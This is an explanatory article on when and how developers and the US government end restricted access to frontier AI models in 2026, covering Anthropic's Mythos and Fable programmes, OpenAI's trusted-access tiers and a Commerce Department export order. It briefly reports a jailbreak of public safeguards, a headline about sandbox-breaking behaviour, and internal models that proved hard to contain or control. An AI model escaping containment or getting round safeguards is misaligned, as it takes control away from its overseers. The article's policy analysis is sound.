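# When and how to end restricted access to frontier AI models

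## What restricted access to an AI model is and why it is meant to be temporary

Restricted access is any arrangement that offers an AI model, or some of its abilities, only to chosen users. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to about fifty organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work, through a programme named Project Glasswing.

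Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, attributes that decision largely to the model's cyber skills and their "inherently dual-use nature". A dual-use capability can be used both to protect and to attack. For example, the same search that lets a maintainer find and fix a flaw also lets an intruder use it to break in. In this debate, "defenders" are the people who protect systems, from software maintainers to hospital security teams.

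In launch text that Willison (2026) excerpted, Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Restricting access for this reason gains time, but the reason no longer applies once the capabilities have spread.

### Forms of access

The narrowest form of restricted access is internal use only. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Next comes partner-only access, where the developer or a government picks the organisations and takes no open applications. Verified access is wider, because anyone may apply by proving their identity and purpose. Companies often call this trusted access, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 2026 announcement of a model for security work, comes with such an application form.

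Under general access with safeguards, anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, and training, filters and monitoring stop it from giving dangerous help. The broadest form of access is open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download and run and that nobody can recall. Open weights can still be hard to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for the model, so most small organisations cannot use it even though the download is free.

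The step from hosted access to open weights differs in kind from the earlier steps. A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

A developer can also widen access gradually through a staged release, giving the model to successively larger groups. OpenAI used the term slightly differently in 2019, when it released versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in phases. It published the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the GPT-2 release as the precedent for the arrangements of 2026.

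A developer can restrict a whole model, only certain abilities, or only a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic moved from the first to the other two within weeks. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and hands them to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the same day, with some safeguards lifted, for organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

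So the public got access to the model class, but its most dangerous abilities stayed restricted. Judging whether a restriction has ended therefore requires checking whether the public has access to the model class alone or to those abilities as well.

### The scarcity argument

The usual case for restricting a model rests on five premises:

1. The capability is dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Few people hold it now.
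3. Others will get it later, whatever the present holder does.
4. Defenders can use the delay to prepare.
5. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. A given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders tend to encounter new dangers first. A given level of performance also gets cheaper, so others reach it later. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

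The followers eventually produce a substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for the same dangerous task. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and the arrival of a substitute that others can obtain. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The six-month mark fell at the start of December 2026.

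In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" and argues that a short delay is worth having if people use it to build defences. Toner opposes trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading, because a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so the policy would need ever more intrusive surveillance and would work less and less well. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and had urged more work on adapting to it.

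The argument that a delay gives defenders time to prepare is stronger for software than for biology. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws by June, and the tool that found them can also help write the repairs. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model offers defenders little protection. A delay can still help there, but through slower work such as vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Restrictions on biological help may therefore need to last longer than restrictions on cyber skills, but there is no guarantee that they will.

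The argument also applies only to misuse by people. A developer that holds a model back because it distrusts the model's own behavior needs a different justification, as Toner says of the adaptation case generally. That concern would remain even if a substitute for the model became available.

### Why the argument runs out

Danger does not fade with the calendar. The premises about scarcity, later spread and useful delay do.

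The scarcity of a restricted model's capabilities ends first, as substitutes become available. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to five months earlier. Its 2025 evaluations had put the gap at six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The estimates use different methods, and neither settles when a particular capability stops being scarce, but both imply that substitutes take months to appear.

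As others get the same capability, the remaining delay becomes shorter and less useful. A repair protects people only after someone has tested, shipped and installed it, so work begun in the last weeks of the delay may not be finished before attackers have the same tool.

Commey models the decline in what a restriction withholds by assuming that an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that the actor still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model would add an amount q to the actor's abilities, the restriction still withholds q × e^(−λt) on average at that point. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and at 0.70 for the broad population of defenders. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. At these rates, the restriction withholds 39% of the capability from the attackers after one year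 and 15% after two, compared with 50% and 25% for the defenders.

Casual attackers, by contrast, have few routes to a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and the restriction keeps withholding nearly everything from them until somebody publishes a usable alternative. Whether "few hold it" is true therefore depends on the group, and it can be false for a foreign intelligence service while still true for a teenager. Much of the disagreement over when to lift a restriction arises because people have different groups in mind.

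If substitutes appear at a constant rate, a group that demonstrably has none after a year faces the same expected wait as it did on the first day. The chance that a substitute has appeared still grows as time passes. Falling training costs suggest that the real rate rises over time, which would make old restrictions weaker than a constant rate implies. Either way, the passing of time is a reason to check whether a substitute exists.

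The last premise, that the restriction does more good than harm, then fails almost automatically, because its benefits shrink each month and there is no similar reason for its harms to shrink.

### What a restriction costs

Restricted access most obviously harms the defenders who don't have it. Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations in June, and in the same announcement estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers were likely to need such tools. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that access tiers shut out defenders who were not selected, while attackers still have capable models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "offensive overhang" for the exposure that results when adversaries deploy a capability that defenders cannot use.

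An incident in July 2026 shows how this can happen even with models on general sale. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The team first tried commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. It then did the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2. Commey, who recounts the case, notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers and that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case cannot show how often such refusals occur.

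Sources disagree about how much organizations lose by not having access. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites experts who support the claim in its title, but it also notes that cost and shifting barriers keep smaller firms from the best models. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, add that many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff and money to use a frontier model even if they were given access. The loss is probably largest for capable defenders without access and for everyone who depends on their software.

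Restricting access also hinders research. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that outsiders cannot easily verify a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, including the claim that justifies the restriction. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, reported no known complaints that safeguards were blocking outside safety researchers, but some appeared in the replies. One researcher called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for work on keeping AI systems under control. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought that permanent Fable-type safeguards would badly hamper its measurements of AI research ability. These are individual reports, but they come from people well placed to know.

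Restricting access also benefits the developer and the organisations it admits. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and developers now help decide which security firms work with the best tools. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded organisations have, many of which are outside the United States. Commey argues that the developer gains subscription income, dependent customers and usage data whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company's willingness to continue a restriction is therefore poor evidence that it works. Commercial motives can also favour release, since a company may publish a model's weights to undercut a rival while other people bear the harm from misuse.

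### What ending one too early costs

Premature release gives the capability to people who could not otherwise have obtained it. Safeguards on a hosted model may stop many of them from using it, but safeguards on open weights offer much less protection. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. That cost may deter a casual attacker but would barely hinder a determined one.

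Evidence of realised harm is harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the dangers of open models after a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026, known as "Black October". But disclosing a flaw is also a step towards fixing it, and Lambert sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. The wave shows that the discovery of flaws has sped up, which helps both attackers and defenders.

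A developer that restricts a model for too long can still release it later, although this won't undo any harm defenders suffered in the meantime, whereas a developer that publishes the weights too soon cannot undo the release. This is a good reason to be careful about the last step, publishing the weights, but a weak reason to refuse to expand access from fifty partners to verified applicants, since the developer can reverse that expansion.

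### Conditions, defaults and ossification

A restriction needs something to end it when the reason for it no longer applies. A sunset condition is a date or verifiable event that ends a restriction. For example, a restriction could end on 1 June 2027, or when someone publishes an open-weight model that passes a named test.

A restriction with an end date or review date also needs a default on expiry, which is the rule for what happens if nobody acts by that date. Two restrictions can both be dated 1 June, but one lapses that day unless someone renews it, while the other continues until someone lifts it. In the second case, a reviewer who is busy, cautious or absent extends the restriction by doing nothing.

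Ossification is when a restriction stays in place after its original reason has gone or can no longer be shown. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Whoever lifts a restriction risks being blamed for the next attack and will get little credit for the flaws that newly admitted defenders fix, and people who already have access would lose an advantage.

Ossification is hard to spot when new models keep arriving. In June Anthropic said general release required better safeguards but gave no date. A later entry on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access to version 5.1 as still limited to "a small set of vetted organizations". This could be ossification or a new restriction prompted by a new danger, since version 5.1 improved in cybersecurity and biology. Toner distinguishes between a fixed capability and the frontier. A restriction on a stated capability can end,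 but a restriction on whichever model is newest starts again with every release. Outsiders cannot tell which kind is in force unless the terms name the capability.

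## The companies' own access programmes in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched restricted access programmes in early 2026 without setting a date for ending them. OpenAI also named no condition for ending its programme. Anthropic's condition was better safeguards, and it announced nine weeks later that it had met this condition. Both companies have since widened access, but the general public still cannot use the models' most dangerous abilities.

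### What Anthropic promised in April

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing on 7 April. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover their early use.

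Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of the same class at scale. To do that, it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to refine first on a less dangerous Opus model.

So the condition for ending the restriction was about safeguards, even though the restriction was meant to allow time for repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic later described Glasswing as a window for fixing flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. But the April terms did not cover what would happen if a rival released a similar model before the safeguards were ready, or if the partners finished their repairs early. They also did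 not specify how strong the safeguards had to be or who would test them.

The announcement's only deadline was for a public report, within 90 days, on what Anthropic had learned and what its partners had fixed. Anthropic expected the project to "continue for many months" and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to host such work.

Some outsiders accepted these terms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution justified in this case. Willison quoted an Anthropic test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox, in which the older Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic made this measurement itself, but the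 gap is too large to be chance.

### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to its access programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people per licence, but it favours large suppliers over the small organisations that depend on them.

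Outsiders could not always tell who had access. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been given access. But in September an EU spokesman announced that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 after negotiations with Anthropic and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The June report may have concerned the earlier Mythos Preview, or it may have been premature. The same spokesman said OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models.

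### The split into Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's public statements made it hard to tell how close it was to meeting its condition. On 28 May it reported "swift progress" on safeguards and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Five days later it said it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5.

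Anthropic may have finished the work that week. It also cited tests in which outsiders tried to get round the safeguards. But it had published no pass mark beforehand, so outsiders could neither predict the date nor check afterwards that the safeguards had met the condition. Anthropic set the condition, decided whether it had been met and benefited commercially from the result.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers), the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers catch a broad range of requests so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they redirected most requests about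 biology and chemistry.

A US export order soon interrupted access to both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July.

The set of restricted abilities has since shrunk. In June, Anthropic product head Dianne Penn said that if a student asked Fable 5 for help finding flaws in a piece of software, it would hand the request to Opus 4.8 (Reuters, carried by the South China Morning Post as *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version could search for flaws for anyone. It still could not write exploits, and it passed requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to an Opus model.

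This is the clearest case in either company's programmes of lifting a restriction on a particular ability. The restriction ended after about three months, and no published condition triggered the change. Anthropic explained the change by saying that finding flaws helps make software safer.

Anthropic also publishes figures on how often its safeguards interrupt users. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. These figures don't measure how much of the restriction has been lifted, because blocks can fall when the classifiers make fewer mistakes as well as when the company permits more. The September drop had both causes.

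### From chosen partners to applicants

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it said it would "soon" open a wider programme to which security organisations could apply. The programme opened on 6 October, almost four months later.

In the meantime, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 on 21 August, through a product called Claude Security. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not give the model instructions of their own. Anthropic reasoned that direct access poses the greatest danger because it lets a malicious user steer the model. However, defenders get only the help that the product's designers anticipated, and a team investigating an unfamiliar break-in may well need something else.

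Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the October change, which created three tiers of verified access. The existing Cyber Verification Program had offered only Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of reduced safeguards. The current terms, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are as follows.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
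|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

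Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier and need no new approval for current models. Six months after the launch, verified access has thus largely replaced partner-only access. Anthropic still runs the programme, and the independent body it suggested in April has not taken over. Anthropic reviews each new Specialized application with the US government.

Under the October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, an organisation that is allowed to apply can still be refused for reasons it can do little about, including the risk that a government might compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

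Anthropic gives no date or event after which users will no longer need verification. The only date in its terms is 15 December 2026, from which Defense Access users must use phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use long-lived access keys.

Access for biology has widened in the same way, but more slowly. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. By November any organisation doing beneficial biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

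The life-sciences programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a biologist who joins does not also gain access to expert hacking capabilities. Anthropic can therefore end one restriction and keep the other, which it could not do while it restricted the whole model.

Anthropic has formal risk tiers for biology, but they are of little use for deciding when to end a restriction. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next tier and so kept the safeguards it had used for Mythos 5. Such tests can show when a stronger model needs stronger safeguards, but a model does not become less capable with time. Repeating the test next year would therefore give the same result, even if everyone else had an equivalent model by then.

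### Why the model's name no longer settles the matter

By autumn, Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was no longer its best at hacking. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed.

Anthropic reports the same order on two other tests. Opus 5.5 led by 81.3% to 78.3% on rediscovering known software flaws and by 82.6% to 79.1% on designing proteins. The company gives no margins of error with these scores, so the leads could be noise. Still, in October it described Opus 5.5 as its "most capable cyber model yet".

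The version of Opus 5.5 sold to the public blocks most cyber work. Verified users get the same model with fewer blocks, under the same three tiers as Mythos. The restriction used to apply to one model, but it now applies to cyber abilities in any model that has them.

A sunset condition needs to specify the ability it covers, such as writing a working exploit for an unknown flaw, and how to test for it. A rule that restricted only "Mythos-class models" would not have covered Opus 5.5. Ending the restriction on Mythos 5.1 would have changed little if the safeguards on its abilities stayed in place.

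Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November, put the restricted models back in the lead with 76.3%. It is also cheaper than its predecessors, at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once a partner had used up its credits.

The same comparison lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, almost level with Mythos 5.1. Each company's scores come from different tasks, so the two numbers are not enough to tell whether OpenAI has caught up or whether one model is a substitute for the other.

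### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI relied on verification from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, alongside the coding model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Automated monitoring for suspicious activity could hinder legitimate security work, and the programme was meant to reduce this problem for people who had established their identity and purpose. Teams that needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

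OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many cyber-capable models, some with open weights, would soon be widely available from different providers. OpenAI used this prediction to argue for giving defenders strong tools first, but did not say what should happen to the programme once those models arrived. It called the programme a pilot and expected it to change, but set no review date.

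On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI added tiers to its access programme. Users approved for the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions on tasks such as researching software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but began with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. US government agencies were not among the first users.

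Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still decides whom to verify and at which tier, but it does not name a fixed group of beneficiaries in advance. This distinguished it from Anthropic in April, but the two companies' programmes have looked much more alike since October. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which replaced its earlier restricted model and still requires an application after nine months of restricted access.

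OpenAI also restricts help with biology, including access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. It asks applicants for trusted access to prove their identity and affiliation, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. This test suits a university laboratory better than an independent researcher. A separate scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have contracts with it. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

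### Google and other developers

In June Axios described the leading laboratories as converging on selective access, but its examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI. There is less evidence for Google. It received Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, and in October it offered its own Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked that model first on its general index at the time (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026).

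A limited preview of this kind counts as restricted access, but companies also use previews to find faults or to cope with a shortage of computing power, so this one does not show that Google has a security programme comparable to the other two. A voluntary restriction binds only the company that adopts it, and Moonshot instead published the weights of Kimi K3 within days.

### Models that nobody outside can use

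Some models have no access programme because their developers have not released them. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest of them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

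Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The worry here is the models' own behaviour, so it would remain even if substitutes became available. A condition for ending this kind of restriction would have to be based on evidence about how the model behaves, and the developer would need that evidence for its own staff's use of the model too.

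Internal models also make the lag harder to measure. Outsiders usually count from the day the developer announces a model, but the capability exists earlier, at least six weeks earlier in the case of Mythos Preview. If a developer never announces a model, outsiders may not know there is a lag to measure.

### Terms and present state, early December 2026

| Programme | Stated condition for ending the restriction | End date | Present state |
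|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April) | Safeguards strong enough to release the model class widely | None | Model class public since June, with safeguards; members moving to the Specialized tier |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, expanded October) | None | None | Open to applicants in three tiers; covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, September) | None | None | Open to applicants; relaxes biology safeguards only |
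| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, February) | None | None | Tiered; GPT-6 Cyber available by application |
| Biology access (OpenAI) | None stated | None stated | Vetted applicants and select institutions |
| Unreleased internal models (both companies) | No public terms | None | Internal use only, according to Axios |

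## Government limits on model access in 2026

In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, and US officials asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back from the public. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but officials had not published in advance the conditions for ending either one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a more regular process. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before chosen companies get it, but sets no limit on how long those companies can have the model before the public does.

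### The letter of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs US export controls. From then on, the company needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

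Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice requiring one company to get a licence for exports that the published rules would otherwise allow. Officials can issue such a letter quickly because they don't have to write a general rule first. But other companies can't tell from it what the rule is, and in this case even the recipient had to guess the reason.

Two explanations later emerged. Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn. The administration also said that Amazon had reported a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of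 Anthropic's Mythos*.

The two explanations are consistent, since a jailbreak of the public model could give a foreign agency the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. Anthropic thought the problem was much smaller. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said the flaws found this way were minor and already public.

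Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. While the models were offline, the government did not publicly explain its concern, so customers could not judge how close Anthropic was to resolving it.

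The shutdown also cut off safety testers. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of its tests, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Doubts about the legal authority

Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

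Both grounds assume that the department has power over the thing in question, and Mayer Brown doubts this for several reasons:

- **The model as a controlled item.** The law covers "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not say which items the models were necessary for. An earlier rule, from January 2025, had covered model weights but not models as such.
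- **Remote use as an export.** A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, and the weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.
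- **The worldwide scope.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. The letter covered every foreign person everywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

The point about remote use is probably the most damaging, because it relies on opinions the department itself still publishes. But Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing a risk.

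No other department had to agree to the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. House members had already asked about the interagency process in their 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

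Published accounts of the 12 June letter mention no expiry date for the restriction and no condition for lifting it, even though one of the letter's legal grounds covers only interim controls. Going by those accounts, the restriction would have continued until Lutnick decided otherwise. The department has a category for temporary export classifications, which Mayer Brown suggests it could use to publish a common threshold for all developers.

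One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington, DC, on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to a model they needed for their work. The Californian company, which makes software for lawyers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. It argued that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

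Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and by early December there was no reported ruling in the case. An order this short can cause harm and be withdrawn before a court decides whether it was lawful. The department's claim of authority therefore remains untested, and the department could make it again.

### How the restriction ended

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that a list of approved organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, but starting with vetted users made sense if officials feared a jailbreak, because a public release depends on the safeguards holding against everyone.

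Lutnick's stated reason was that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Axios, which saw the letter, reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed three commitments that Anthropic had given in return:

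1. to look for security risks proactively and address them
2. to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
3. to report malicious activity to the government

These commitments come closest to a published end condition, but outsiders learned of them only after the restriction ended. The two sides had negotiated them privately, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

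The three terms would also make a poor sunset condition for anyone copying them. All three concern how Anthropic will behave from now on, so an observer could never confirm that the company has finished fulfilling them. None depends on whether rivals have a similar model or whether defenders have finished their repairs. Anthropic brought the models back with new guardrails, so it had probably fixed the reported weakness too, but the public terms include no test that the fix had to pass.

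Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Keeping that option is reasonable in case a safeguard fails. However, "circumstances" could mean almost anything, so a customer who builds a product on these models can't tell what would cause them to lose access again.

Lifting the order did not restore everyone's access to Mythos 5 either. Anthropic had offered the model to foreign partners before the shutdown, but on 9 July Quartz still described it as restricted to a narrow set of American organisations. It is unclear how much of this delay the government caused, because Anthropic had its own restrictions in place throughout.

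### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback.

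OpenAI's own safety rules did not require this. The company judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of the rules' "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own.

OpenAI also said it was phasing the release partly because such tests can't capture every possible misuse. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had been planning an "open access launch" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The government's request therefore seems to have been the deciding reason for the phased release.

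OpenAI agreed to the preview but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the delay as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

CAISI evaluated the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. The officials included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, and the public rollout began the next day.

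Government approval ended the preview after 13 days. OpenAI's other customers knew more in advance than Anthropic's had. They had a rough timetable, which proved accurate, and they knew that the government was involved. But neither OpenAI nor the government had published the criteria the model had to meet before the preview could end.

### What the executive order limits

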